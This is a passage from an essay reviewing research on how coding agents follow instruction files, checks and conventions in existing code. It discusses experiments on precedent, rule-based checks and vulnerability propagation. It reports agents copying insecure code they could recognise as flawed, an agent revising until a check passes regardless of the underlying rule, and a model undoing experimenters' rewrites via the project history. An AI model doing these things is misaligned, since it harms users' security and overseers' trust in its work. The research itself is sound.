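Sharma tested the system on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5.2. The repositories had no instruction files, so he had a model write them from existing documentation, style settings and build configuration. With the instruction file alone, 67.0% of the agent's final changes had no violations. Adding the checks and up to five rounds of correction raised this to 88.3%. When another language model reviewed the changes instead, 50.3% had no violations.

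In this experiment, the checks also seem to have helped the agent solve its tasks. It fixed 57.3% of the issues with them and 53.0% without them (p = 0.031).

The compliance figures need more caution because Sharma measured compliance with the same checks that had given the agent its feedback. An agent that keeps revising until a check passes will do well on that check, even if the check doesn't match the rule. Human reviewers agreed with 82.8% of 384 violations that the system had flagged in existing code. Voria and colleagues had more trouble converting instructions into scripts automatically. They got an accepted script for only 62.9% of the instructions that seemed checkable, and 71.3% of a sample of those scripts did what the instruction required.

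A check can also impose more than the developer intended. Sharma's system interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere in the project, even if the developer had only one folder in mind. He argues that developers can correct a rule that is too strict, while unnoticed violations pile up. That may be right, but the system, not the developer, added the extra strictness.

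### Rules that the code already breaks

Sharma's checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing repositories, even though the rules came from those repositories' own documents and settings. Developers' instruction files also sometimes disagree with the code. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 of these files with the code they describe. The files were mostly accurate about where things are, with an estimated 2.2% of 41,090 references to folders and files being wrong.

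Rules about which parts of a program may import which others did worse. Of the 184 that Ghimire and Damian could check, existing code violated at least 33 (18%) when the rules were written, and nearly all of those violations persisted. In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first instruction file. One project bans a standard Go library from its business code, which imported it 107 times. In another, the developers tell agents not to use an interface library because "we are actively removing it". The project had 132 imports of that library when they wrote the rule and 74 at the last count.

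Rules like these often describe the architecture a team wants instead of the one it has, as a rule against `NotFound` would if the old handlers still raised it. Stating where the code is heading may be the most valuable thing a written rule can add, since an agent can't learn from counting existing examples that the most common pattern is being phased out. But most of the files include no warning that the old code is out of date, so the agent finds a rule and 107 counterexamples to it. Direct experiments can test whether it follows the rule or the examples.

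New violations were rare in these projects. Ghimire and Damian confirmed them in 5 of 1,728 commits with signs of agent involvement (0.29%) and 9 of 5,752 other commits (0.16%), too few to establish a difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Voria and colleagues' finding that compliance with architecture instructions averaged only 38.2%. That figure covers just 40 instructions of various kinds, and most commits that touch a restricted folder give the agent no reason to add a forbidden import.

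### Whether more specification can hurt

Writing everything down might mislead a model with extra detail. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on programming problems with information removed. Deleting one constraint from each problem in HumanEval, a set of short function descriptions, lowered success by an average of 11.8 percentage points. In LiveCodeBench, whose longer problems also include examples and input formats, success fell by only 0.9 points, apparently because the longer descriptions repeat enough information to make up for the missing constraint.

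The small average drop on LiveCodeBench is the net result of many changes in both directions. When a constraint was removed from the problems, the average model failed about 39 that it had previously solved and solved about 29 that it had previously failed. One of the improved problems is to find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city in a loop-free road network. The traveler covers each road twice, except those on the longest path, so the answer is twice the total road length minus the length of that path. In the example, the total is 9 and the longest path is 7, which gives 11.

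Given the full description, a model subtracted the longest single road, of length 4, and got 14. The description limited each road's length to a billion and elsewhere warned about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store). After Akli and colleagues deleted the limit, the model found the right method. They suggest that the limit and the warning had together led it to a familiar but wrong solution.

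That explanation is plausible for this problem, but the wider pattern may be mostly chance. In LiveCodeBench, 27 problems improved in at least two models after losing a constraint, compared with about 31 expected if each model's gains had fallen on problems at random. When Akli and colleagues made the wording vaguer instead, 69 problems did, compared with about 58 expected by chance. Their totals also imply that typing errors and formatting noise, which remove no requirement, produced 296 gains across all models, almost the same as the 294 from deleting a constraint, so any change to a prompt seems to flip some borderline results.

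The study therefore gives little reason to keep instructions vague. In *ANCHOR*, adding about eight constraints to each task raised the share of tasks completed by 0.7 points on average in the main set of combinations, so extra requirements didn't generally stop agents from fixing the issue either. But if a repository repeats information as LiveCodeBench does, many instructions will duplicate what the agent can already read.

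### What rules and checks leave to existing code

In the Flask example, one line in the instruction file could require the agent to raise `NotFound` for a missing task. Judging by the `# @tracked` experiment, a strong current model would probably comply most of the time, and a search of the syntax tree could catch many of the cases where it didn't. A test that checks the HTTP response would miss them, because both versions return the same 404.

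But somebody has to think of a rule before it can be written. The one-line request for an endpoint left at least seven choices open, and a larger feature would leave many more. Developers will never write rules for most of these choices, often because they don't notice them. When there is no rule, the agent has only the surrounding code and its own defaults to go on. Existing code contains answers to many questions that nobody thought to ask, though some of the answers are accidents or out of date.

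Rules and checks also depend on existing work more than the strict version of this view allows. Regehr would have measured Claude's compiler against GCC. JustHTML's author started with an existing test suite, and Sharma's instruction files came from documents and settings already in the repositories. Ma and colleagues told their agents to match a running program and, in their tests, defined correct behavior as what that program did.

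In that last case, the existing code was the specification because somebody had declared that the new version must match it and had built tests to enforce this. Most code in most repositories has no such declaration.

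## Does surrounding code narrow a model's choices or redirect them?

Zhu and colleagues built the Flask repository without declaring its endpoints to be a specification. They changed one detail of the existing code, kept the task and its tests the same, and counted how often the agent's new endpoint changed too. They did 5,625 runs, 15 for each combination of agent, choice and condition. The repeated runs show both which choice is most common and how much an agent's choices vary, which makes it possible to distinguish narrowing from redirecting.

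The task identifier is the simplest example. An endpoint can return it as a number with `task.id` or as a string with `str(task.id)`. To make an existing endpoint a precedent for strings, Zhu and colleagues changed only that expression. A separate program then recorded which form the agent's code used. The researchers treated the other five choices the same way: the two field names, the `data` wrapper, the handling of a missing task and the code for priority labels.

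Three of the six existing endpoints create, update and list tasks, and the other three do the same for projects. The agents were Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol.

### A complete reversal with no change in entropy

With all six endpoint files deleted, every agent returned the identifier as a number in all 15 runs. The other choices were almost as consistent, and the only exception in 360 runs was a Sonnet run that used if-statements for the priority labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to do the job in Python and Flask. Returning a string, for example, takes an extra conversion that the task gives no reason for. Many human programmers would presumably have made the same choices, so the agreement between two companies' models may not come from anything peculiar to their training.

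When all six endpoints returned strings, all 60 runs did too. Across the six choices, the agents followed unanimous precedent that contradicted their defaults in 359 of 360 runs. This time the exception was a Sonnet run that kept its usual name for a yes/no field.

For 22 of the 24 combinations of agent and choice, all 15 runs went one way without precedent and the opposite way with it, so the measured entropy was zero both times. In each condition, one combination had a single run that differed from the other 14, which gives an entropy of 0.35 bits. Average entropy across all 24 combinations was therefore 0.015 bits in both conditions, although the existing code had changed almost every output.

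Pass's measure of a prompt's value reflects the change. Based on 60 runs for each condition, the probability of a string identifier was very likely below 5% before the change and above 95% after it. By the simple version of the measure, the six string handlers had a value of at least about 4 bits for the string version.

Fifteen identical runs are a small sample. An agent that chose strings 18% of the time, with a true entropy of 0.68 bits, would still choose numbers in all 15 runs about once in 20 attempts. Such cases can't have been common, since only one run in 360 departed from the shared defaults. The average entropy without precedent was probably no more than 0.1 bits, so there was almost no variation for existing code to narrow.

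### Mixed code made the agents less consistent

Real repositories are often less uniform than this one. Zhu and colleagues also changed only one, two or three of the task files and left the project files as they were. The table shows how many of 15 runs adopted the version in the changed files, with the entropy in bits in parentheses.

| Agent and new version | No endpoints | 1 task file | 2 task files | 3 task files | All 6 files |
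|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, string identifiers | 0 (0) | 10 (0.92) | 12 (0.72) | 15 (0) | 15 (0) |
| Opus, string identifiers | 0 (0) | 2 of 14 (0.59) | 9 (0.97) | 15 (0) | 15 (0) |
| GPT-6 Sol, string identifiers | 0 (0) | 1 (0.35) | 14 (0.35) | 15 (0) | 15 (0) |
| Sonnet, `NotFound` error | 0 (0) | 8 (1.00) | 11 (0.84) | 15 (0) | 15 (0) |
| Sonnet, `data` wrapper | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2 (0.57) | 8 (1.00) | 15 (0) |
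| Opus, `is_completed` | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 15 (0) | 15 (0) |
| Average entropy, all 24 combinations | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With one changed file, Sonnet's identifiers became almost as unpredictable as its error handling. GPT-6 Sol's results were close to the hypothetical reversal from 0.99 to 0.01. It returned strings in 1 of 15 runs with one string file and in 14 of 15 with two, so its usual choice reversed even though its entropy was 0.35 bits in both cases.

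Opus changed abruptly. It never wrote `is_completed` until all three task files used it, and then always did, as if it had chosen one hypothesis and dropped the other. Sonnet's error handling looks more like a weighted average of two hypotheses.

Pooled over all choices, agents adopted the new version 0% of the time when no task file used it, 21% with one file, 49% with two and 96% with three. For the priority labels, the new version was the agents' own default. Without that choice, the rates with one, two and three files are 16%, 44% and 96%.

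A pooled rate of 49% corresponds to an entropy of 1 bit, but the average entropy within single combinations of agent and choice was only about half a bit. Pooling mixes differences between agents and between choices with variation from run to run. Someone who uses one agent on one choice sees only the variation from run to run.

Entropy rose and then fell as precedent accumulated, much as in the worked example with two house styles, but here the handlers contradicted each other. The instruction to follow existing conventions is hard to obey when the code has two conflicting ones. Some of the variation may come from that ambiguity, and a human programmer might also have been inconsistent.

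### Which files the agents followed

When all three task files used one version and all three project files used the other, the agents followed the task files in 347 of 360 runs. They did so in the same number of runs after Zhu and colleagues swapped the two versions. The agents therefore followed the project files only 4% of the time when there were three of them, and never when there were one or two. When only project files used string identifiers, none of 180 runs returned a string.

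Sonnet used the convention in the task files even though it had the project files, which followed a different one, in its context. The project files appeared in context in all 45 of the Sonnet runs where they contained string identifiers, and in 22 of the transcripts the agent explicitly discusses the conflicting formats.

This fits the older finding that code is most predictable from other code nearby. But the task files differed from the project files in both location and subject matter, so Zhu and colleagues can't tell which mattered. A repository that kept task and project handlers in one file might give a different result.

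The project files did have an effect when they agreed with the task files. When only the task files wrapped their replies in a `data` field, Sonnet did so in 8 of 15 runs and Opus in 9. When the project files did too, both agents wrapped every reply. Sonnet's entropy fell from 1 bit to zero, so its choices narrowed. But Sonnet's choice didn't measurably vary in an empty repository, so the matching project files removed only the variation that the mixed repository had introduced.

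Zhu and colleagues also found that it mattered which task file contained an example. They moved the examples between the files that create, update and list tasks, and counted how many of 15 runs followed them.

| Agent and new version | Create | Update | List | Create and update | Create and list | Update and list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, string identifiers | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11–15 | 11–15 | 11–15 |
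| GPT-6 Sol, string identifiers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Opus, string identifiers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Sonnet, `projectId` | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

With two string files, GPT-6 Sol always returned numbers, always returned strings, or split almost evenly between them, depending on which two files they were. One example in the list file influenced Sonnet's field names more than two examples elsewhere did. Placement had no clear effect on Opus.

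Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the list file had so much influence. My best guess is that it had the most similar purpose, since listing tasks and fetching one task both read data and return it, while the other endpoints change it. Nobody has tested that. Whatever the reason, the worked example was too simple because it gave every handler equal weight. A developer can't predict what an agent will do just by counting how many files follow each convention.

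### Rules against examples

In the next experiment, all six endpoints contradicted what the researchers wanted, and the researchers tried different ways of telling the agent what to do instead. For identifiers, the written rule was to use strings in the new endpoint, with a statement that this took precedence over the existing handlers. The example was a line of code, `"id": str(task.id)`, with no statement of priority. The table shows how many runs out of 15 both passed the tests and used the requested version.

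| Agent and requested version | No guidance | Example | Rule | Rule and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, string identifiers | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, string identifiers | 0 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Sonnet, `data` wrapper | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol, `data` wrapper | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total of 60 | 0 | 38 | 59 | 60 |

The rule redirected both agents almost completely, and their choices were consistent. The example worked every time for GPT-6 Sol, but its effect on Sonnet varied widely, from none in some cases to working about half the time in others. In a separate test, agents followed the same rules in all 60 runs, whether they read them in the task description or in an instruction file.

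Zhu and colleagues suggest that an example is one more precedent competing with the others, while a stated priority settles the conflict. That explains the general pattern but not Sonnet's identifiers. Sonnet had followed a single string example in the list file in 10 of 15 runs, even though five files returned numbers, but it never followed the same expression when it appeared in the request itself.

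Each rule also included a claim of priority over the old code, so this experiment can't show whether a rule without one would have been enough. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written engineering standard that contradicted the working code on matters such as how to store amounts of money. The agents followed the standard on every contested decision in 39 trials, even when it required the worse practice. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested newer models and found that 90.1% of choices followed an outdated instruction file over uniform code. When one added sentence gave the code precedence, 91.4% of choices followed the code.

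Mohammadi and colleagues also report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the near-perfect effect of unanimous precedent. When agents had no written standard, only code that demonstrated the better convention, they followed it in 33% of decisions. This is possibly because each trial involved more than 100 decisions on average, spread over a series of new handlers. An agent that started with its own default would soon have had its own handlers as precedents for that default. The choices also differed from those in the Flask experiment, and some conventions may be harder to notice.

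### The same test in real repositories

The Flask repository is tiny, and the prompts in its precedent runs included an instruction to follow existing conventions. To see whether the results depended on these conditions, Zhu and colleagues rewrote handlers in four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript, and gave the agents no guidance about the choice.

In all 945 runs that passed the tests and that the researchers could classify, the agents followed the error handling in the existing handlers for the resource they were extending. Changing the handlers for another resource made no difference. Since the agents always followed both versions of the error handling, at least one version must have differed from their default. Existing code can therefore determine how an agent handles errors even when nobody asks it to be consistent.

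The `data` wrapper was less predictable. No agent added one when the local handlers returned plain replies, but only 148 of 210 runs (70%) used it when the local handlers did. GPT-6 Sol used it in 11 to 15 of each set of 15 runs. Sonnet always used it in two of the projects but never in its 30 runs on the Go project, including the 15 where the handlers for the other resource also used it. In another project, Sonnet used it in 3 of 15 runs when only the local handlers did (0.72 bits of entropy) and in 6 of 15 when both groups did (0.97 bits).

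In the Flask repository, the same agent had wrapped every reply once all six endpoints wrapped theirs. The difference may be due to the instruction to follow conventions or to something about the real projects. Finding out which would require runs with and without the instruction in the same repository.

A written rule was more reliable than precedent. When every local handler returned a plain reply, a rule in the instruction file produced working, wrapped replies in 117 of 120 runs, compared with none of 120 without it. The 117 include all 15 of Sonnet's runs in the Go project, where precedent had produced no such replies in 30 runs.

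### Choices that vary from the start

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments used a single family of Flask tasks, and that the open-source tests covered only two choices. They used different execution settings for the runs with precedent and the runs without it. Each agent combines a model with particular software, so the differences between agents may not come from the models. These limitations seem unlikely to explain a complete reversal, but small differences between individual cells are less reliable.

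A bigger limitation for the question of narrowing is that all six choices were almost fixed to begin with, while larger decisions vary far more. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that seven runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task, with no design instructions, produced between 41 and 626 lines of hand-written CSS, the code that controls a web page's appearance. Six runs of Opus 4.7 produced between 273 and 395 lines.

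An existing design system might narrow that range a great deal, and the Flask experiment can't rule this out.

### Rebuilding a missing file

The endpoint choices all had two acceptable answers. A stricter test of existing code as a specification is whether it determines what a missing part of the program must do. *RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) took 366 files from recent Python projects, deleted the import statements and the contents of every function, and had models rebuild them. The models could see the function names, their parameters and any built-in descriptions, though 54.5% of the files had no such descriptions. They could also read the other files in that part of the project, its documentation and descriptions of the libraries it used.

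Hong and colleagues checked the rebuilt files with 10,785 tests, all of which the original files passed. GPT-5 did best when models were given all the material at once. Of the files it rebuilt, 37.57% passed every test, and the average file passed 60.43% of its tests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

A model can fail such a test because it missed something the surrounding code determines, or because the test requires a detail the surrounding code leaves open. The second cause must account for some of the errors. Hong and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.1 to write tests sensitive to details of the implementation, and 41.3% of the tests check a file's internal logic. A different but reasonable implementation could fail those tests.

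But the internal tests were easier. GPT-5 passed all of them for 45.65% of files, compared with 35.37% for the tests of how other files use the code. If missing information were the main problem, the opposite result would be more likely, because other files reveal more about how they call a function than about how it works internally. The models probably relied on general programming knowledge for the internal logic and failed to use much of the evidence about how other files use the code.

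Giving GPT-5 Mini more code did little to help. When Hong and colleagues merged parts of the same project, roughly doubling the average context, the model's average share of passed tests rose by only one percentage point. Pointing it to relevant code worked better. As an agent with ordinary search commands, it rebuilt 31.22% of files perfectly. With extra tools that, among other things, listed which files called the missing code and checked for syntax errors, it rebuilt 38.78%. The lists of calling files may not account for all of that improvement.

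Every version of the benchmark includes surrounding code, so it can't separate that code's effect on the score from the effects of function names and training. It also measures correctness rather than variation. Still, it limits the conclusions the Flask results support. Existing code can very reliably settle a choice between two familiar alternatives without giving a model enough information to reconstruct a component's full behavior.

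### Changing the code's form but not its behavior

If agents copy the form of existing code so readily, changing that form might also affect whether they can fix a bug. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 54 real software issues, using 14 kinds of rewrite that leave a program's behavior unchanged. Some are changes a programmer might make, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of an if-statement. Others are strange, such as inserting `not not` before a condition or adding a do-nothing method whose name comes from the bug report.

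Mahmud and colleagues tested 16 configurations, combining four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with two kinds of agent software and two benchmarks. They ran every agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, for 17,280 runs in total. Each rewritten version combined three randomly chosen kinds of rewrite.

The agents fixed fewer issues after the rewrites in 13 of the 16 configurations. The largest drop was 6.7 percentage points, about two-thirds of which came from three issues. Six of the drops were statistically significant, while fewer than one would be expected by chance alone. Costs rose more consistently. On one benchmark, successful runs became more expensive in all eight configurations, by up to 23%.

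These effects are small compared with the reversals in the Flask experiment, even though the rewrites changed around 7% of the source lines and always included the files that needed fixing. The form of the surrounding code has the most influence on choices that nothing else determines. Here, the bug report and tests still defined success, and an agent could write its fix in many styles and pass, which likely explains the small effects.

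The comparison isn't exact, because Mahmud and colleagues didn't record whether the agents copied the rewritten style into their fixes. They also mixed natural rewrites with bizarre ones. In one run, Opus searched for a term from the bug report and got distracted by useless strings that contained it, which has little to do with a project's conventions. In another, MiniMax M2.5 checked the project's history, found the commit that had added the rewrites and undid them. The researchers describe one version of the experiment with only natural rewrites and another that doesn't rewrite the files the agents need to fix, but they didn't run either.

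### How the three views fare

"Your codebase is the prompt" is too broad a summary. The results from 359 of 360 runs in the Flask repository and 945 of 945 in real projects support the view that existing code is the specification, but three files for a neighboring resource had almost no influence. The effect also depends on whether the nearby code is consistent. Bleecher Snyder's advice to repair old code instead of correcting the agent works best if someone finishes the repair. An agent that had reliably copied a bad convention may become erratic when two of the three files are fixed, and a developer could easily mistake that for a worse model.

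Training settles most choices in an empty repository, but not once the existing endpoints all disagree with the default. Even in mixed code, the default's pull is hard to detect. With one, two and three supporting task files, agents used a lookup table, their default for priority labels, in 27, 43 and 60 of 60 runs. They raised `NotFound`, which contradicted their default, in 27, 42 and 60. These are different choices, so one could be easier to change for other reasons, but a strong default should have produced a larger gap. Training may matter more for how readily a particular agent follows precedent. Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol had identical defaults for the `data` wrapper and behaved in opposite ways in the Go project, although their software also differs.

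Written rules had the most reliable effect of anything Zhu and colleagues tried, which supports the view that developers should state what they want. The claim that *only* rules and checks act as a specification is harder to defend. The hidden tests accepted both versions of every endpoint, so they didn't determine any of the six choices. In the Flask runs, a written rule told the agents to follow existing conventions, so the rule could count as the specification, with the code supplying the details. That explanation might work for the `data` wrapper, which Sonnet adopted in every run when told to follow a repository that always used it, and often ignored when left to decide for itself. It doesn't work for error handling in the open-source projects, where the agents followed the local code without such a rule.

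## Can a model tell a rule from an accident?

When all six endpoints in the Flask experiment returned string identifiers, the agents did the same, although nothing in the code explained the choice. In a real project, there might be a good reason, such as another program that can't handle very large numbers. Or the first programmer might have picked strings on a whim and others copied the file. Here, researchers had chosen them for the experiment. An agent that only copies would write the same seventh endpoint in all three situations.

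A norm is a pattern that maintainers expect contributors to follow. Existing code contains norms, but also habits nobody cares about and mistakes nobody has noticed, and it seldom includes the reasons that would tell them apart. Because agents reliably follow nearby code, they will also copy its mistakes unless they can recognize them.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

Research on robots still provides a good argument for trusting existing arrangements. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that when people have been acting in an environment, its current state is already optimized for what they want. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and she forgets to mention that the robot shouldn't break it. But Alice has been walking around the room herself, and she would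 probably have knocked the vase over by now if she didn't care about it.

To turn this into a calculation, Shah and colleagues describe each state of the room by a few features, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's preferences are a set of weights on those features, written $\theta$. If the robot had watched her, it could look for the weights that best explain her actions. It sees only the final state $s_0$, so it adds up every past that could have led there:

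$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p(s_{-T})$ is the probability that the room started in a particular state $T$ steps ago, $\pi_t$ is the probability that someone with preferences $\theta$ would take action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the probability that the action leads to the next state. Under the model's assumptions, Alice nearly always picks the best action when the choice matters a lot and acts almost at random when it doesn't. The robot then looks for the $\theta$ that makes the observed state most probable.

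Suppose, using invented numbers, that Alice crosses a room ten times and has two equally short routes, one of which goes through a vase. If she doesn't care about vases, she picks a route at random each time, and the vase survives with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. If she does care, it almost certainly survives. A robot that sees the vase intact should therefore multiply its odds that she cares by about 1,000. If the vase were in a corner she never walks through, it would be intact either way, and the robot would learn nothing from it.

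Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm in small grid worlds. Both the algorithm and a simpler method, which penalizes any change to the features of the initial state, avoided breaking the vase. They differed in a world with a toy train that stops unless somebody replaces its battery. The robot found the train running and one of the two original batteries left. The algorithm inferred that Alice was willing to use up batteries to keep the train going, so the robot picked up the remaining battery, waited at the door and left only to deliver it to the train. The simpler method treated using the battery as damage and failed whenever the request mentioned only the door. For a coding agent, this is roughly the difference between preserving whatever exists and working out what it's for.

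The algorithm failed when the vase was on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken. It learned almost nothing about vases, and the robot broke the vase. When the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, the algorithm accounted for pasts in which she might have hit the vase, and the robot went around it.

### Which assumptions hold for a repository

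Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic even for robots. A repository meets some of them better than a living room does, and others less well.

- **The robot knows how the world works.** It needs this to reconstruct possible pasts. A coding agent often doesn't have to reconstruct anything, because version control stores the actual past, including who changed each line and when.
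- **Somebody has chosen the features.** Nobody has done this for a repository. A regularity could concern identifier formats, the order of imports or the length of functions, and an agent has to guess which of these anyone cares about.
- **One person produced the state.** Most repositories have many contributors, who may want different things.
- **The robot has the right time span.** Shah and colleagues warn that a robot that sees only part of a longer plan may infer bad preferences. If maintainers have decided to abandon `NotFound` but haven't rewritten the old handlers, the repository is in the middle of such a plan.

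The argument also depends on people noticing when something is broken. Alice would notice pieces of vase on the floor, but a function's failure to check the length of its input can go unnoticed for years if nobody sends it an input that is too long. The function's survival shows only that nobody has triggered the bug, just as the faraway vase's survival shows only that nobody has gone near it.

The same reasoning gives a useful test for conventions, which is to ask how likely the pattern would be if nobody cared. Suppose a programmer with no instructions returns a numeric identifier 99% of the time. Six numeric endpoints would then turn up by habit alone in about 94% of projects. Finding them multiplies the odds that the maintainers require numbers by only 1.06. Six string endpoints are much better evidence. If one programmer chose strings without a reason and the others copied, that would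 happen 1% of the time, so the pattern multiplies the odds of a requirement by 100. If six programmers had each chosen independently, the factor would be a trillion. (A requirement for strings is presumably also rarer to begin with, which offsets some of this.)

An agent can infer the least about maintainers' preferences from conventions it would follow anyway. It can infer more from an unusual convention, but how much more depends on how many people chose it independently.

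### Counting deviations

Software engineers were trying to separate rules from accidents long before coding agents existed. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) looked for errors in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD. The biggest obstacle was not knowing the rules. Hundreds or thousands of developers had built up Linux's conventions without writing most of them down, so the researchers extracted the rules from the code.

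One kind of evidence leaves no doubt about what the programmer believed. For example, one Linux driver checked whether a pointer called `card` was null (pointed to nothing), and then used the pointer inside the branch that runs only if it is null. Using the pointer there implies that it isn't null, which contradicts the check. Either the check or the use must be wrong, and a tool can report the contradiction without determining which one is wrong. The tool needs only these two pieces of code, regardless of how common either pattern is.

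Other code only suggests a belief. If a programmer calls `spin_lock` and later `spin_unlock`, the two calls may belong together, or it may be a coincidence. Here Engler and colleagues counted. If the calls occur together in 999 of 1,000 cases, the pairing is probably a rule and the exception is probably a bug. They ranked possible errors with the statistic

$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

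where $n$ is the number of cases, $e$ is the number that follow the supposed rule, and $p_0$ is the share they would expect, usually 0.9. For 999 of 1,000 cases, $z$ is 10.4. For 99 of 100 it is 3.0, and for 5 of 6 it is −0.5. The researchers inspected the highest-ranked errors first and stopped when too many turned out to be false alarms. Their tools found hundreds of bugs, many of which led to corrections in the operating systems.

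The method works well for an operating system with thousands of calls to the same functions, but it helps little in a repository with six endpoints, where one exception puts the supposed rule below the expected 90%. Engler and colleagues also used clues such as function names containing "lock" or "unlock" and assertions (statements that a condition must hold). They called these latent specifications because programmers had written them to communicate intent.

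Counting also works only if the majority is right. Engler and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, adding that if programmers aren't usually right, "we have much bigger concerns than a few concurrency bugs." The assumption is reasonable for locks, since a system that usually got them wrong would hardly run, but less so for conventions that a team is trying to abandon. Ghimire and Damian found a project with 132 imports of a library its developers were removing. A count would have classed the old library as the rule and any file using its replacement as a possible error.

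### Faults that look normal

*On the "naturalness" of buggy code* tests a broader version of the same idea, that code is more likely to be wrong when a language model assigns it a low probability. It covers 7,139 bug fixes in ten Java projects and uses the cache model, with each file's cache built from that file. Lines that developers later changed in a bug fix averaged 6.21 bits per token, compared with 5.34 for other lines.

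Buggy lines are more surprising to a model than ordinary code, but the difference is small, partly because developers often change unrelated lines in the same fix. When a fix removed only one line, which makes unrelated changes less likely, that line was about 2 bits more surprising than ordinary code. But an unusual line may just be new. For example, a harmless line that introduced a logger to Facebook's Android software scored 9.9 bits.

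Copying can make a mistake more predictable to a model than the correct code. In the networking project Netty, a programmer wrote an error message about the maximum header size but pasted in the variable for the maximum chunk size. The wrong line scored 2.7 bits and the corrected line 8.4, where a lower score means more predictable code. The wrong line scored low because the project already contained similar text. A tool that ranked code by predictability would have ranked the bug above the fix.

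Bugs that survived for more than nine months were also less surprising than those fixed sooner. For bugs that had lasted more than two years, the fix didn't necessarily make the code more predictable. Agents have more time to follow a long-lived bug as a precedent, and nothing about its frequency or form marks it as a mistake.

### Agents copy faults they can recognize

Language models are known to copy defects from their context. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested two AI coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, with defective code that had been commented out, which left it in the file but stopped it from running. Defects in the generated code reached 58.17%. The assistants repeated defects and also completed defect patterns that were only partly there. Telling them to ignore the commented-out code reduced defects by at most 21.84%. Commenting out code is a fairly clear sign that developers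 have withdrawn it as a precedent, but the assistants still followed it.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on recent models. They kept each task the same and changed only the security of related code elsewhere in the repository. One set of 20 tasks came from five real projects in C and C++. For these, the researchers removed the code at the site of a known vulnerability and asked the agent to fill the gap from a short description. In one case, a neighboring file either included or lacked a bounds check, which stops a program from reading or writing past the end of its data. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file and included the check when the file had one, but omitted it when the file didn't.

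Each agent attempted each version five times. An attempt counted as a success if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the vulnerability no longer did so. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code nearby. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. These tasks can't show how much of the gap arises because insecure examples hurt and how much because secure ones help, since an agent couldn't do them without the surrounding project.

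A second set of 96 tasks does measure the harm from insecure code separately from the help from secure code. Agents built small web applications either alone or next to finished applications that they didn't need for the task. Insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effects are much smaller than in the C and C++ projects, probably because the agents didn't need to read the neighboring applications. Applications with vulnerabilities that couldn't occur in the new one made little consistent difference, so the agents weren't simply writing worse code whenever insecure code was nearby.

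When Sun and colleagues then told agents to follow the repository's structure and style, the gap in the C and C++ projects widened to between 39 and 55 points. It narrowed to between 11 and 32 points when they warned agents not to bring in bugs from existing code or reminded them about security in general. In the web applications, agents also benefited less from secure neighboring code when given the warning than when told to follow existing style. Cautioning the agents seems to have made them rely less on existing code of any kind, instead of helping them reject the bad parts.

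Yet the agents could often recognize the vulnerabilities they had written. Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable code from the C and C++ projects for bugs, and the models identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similarly vulnerable code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence by itself, but the comparison between secure and insecure neighboring code independently shows that neighboring code influenced what the agents wrote.

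For this kind of mistake, a model can often tell that a pattern is bad but doesn't check while it is writing. A review step would probably help, at least with flaws that general knowledge can expose, such as a missing bounds check, which is dangerous in any C program. But whether a web service should return string identifiers depends on the project, so general knowledge can't settle it.

### Finding a rule's limits

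He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, try to settle such questions with evidence from the repository. Their system, RepoNorm, reads a project before any coding task begins. It extracts rules from documents and settings, proposes more rules from patterns in the code, and checks each one against examples and counterexamples. Coding agents then get the accepted rules as files.

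Their main example comes from Jinja, a Python library for generating text such as web pages from templates. Jinja has functions called filters that process data. The filters `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. That suggests a rule:

1. RepoNorm starts with a broad version, which is that any filter that turns a sequence into a single value should return "undefined" for empty input.
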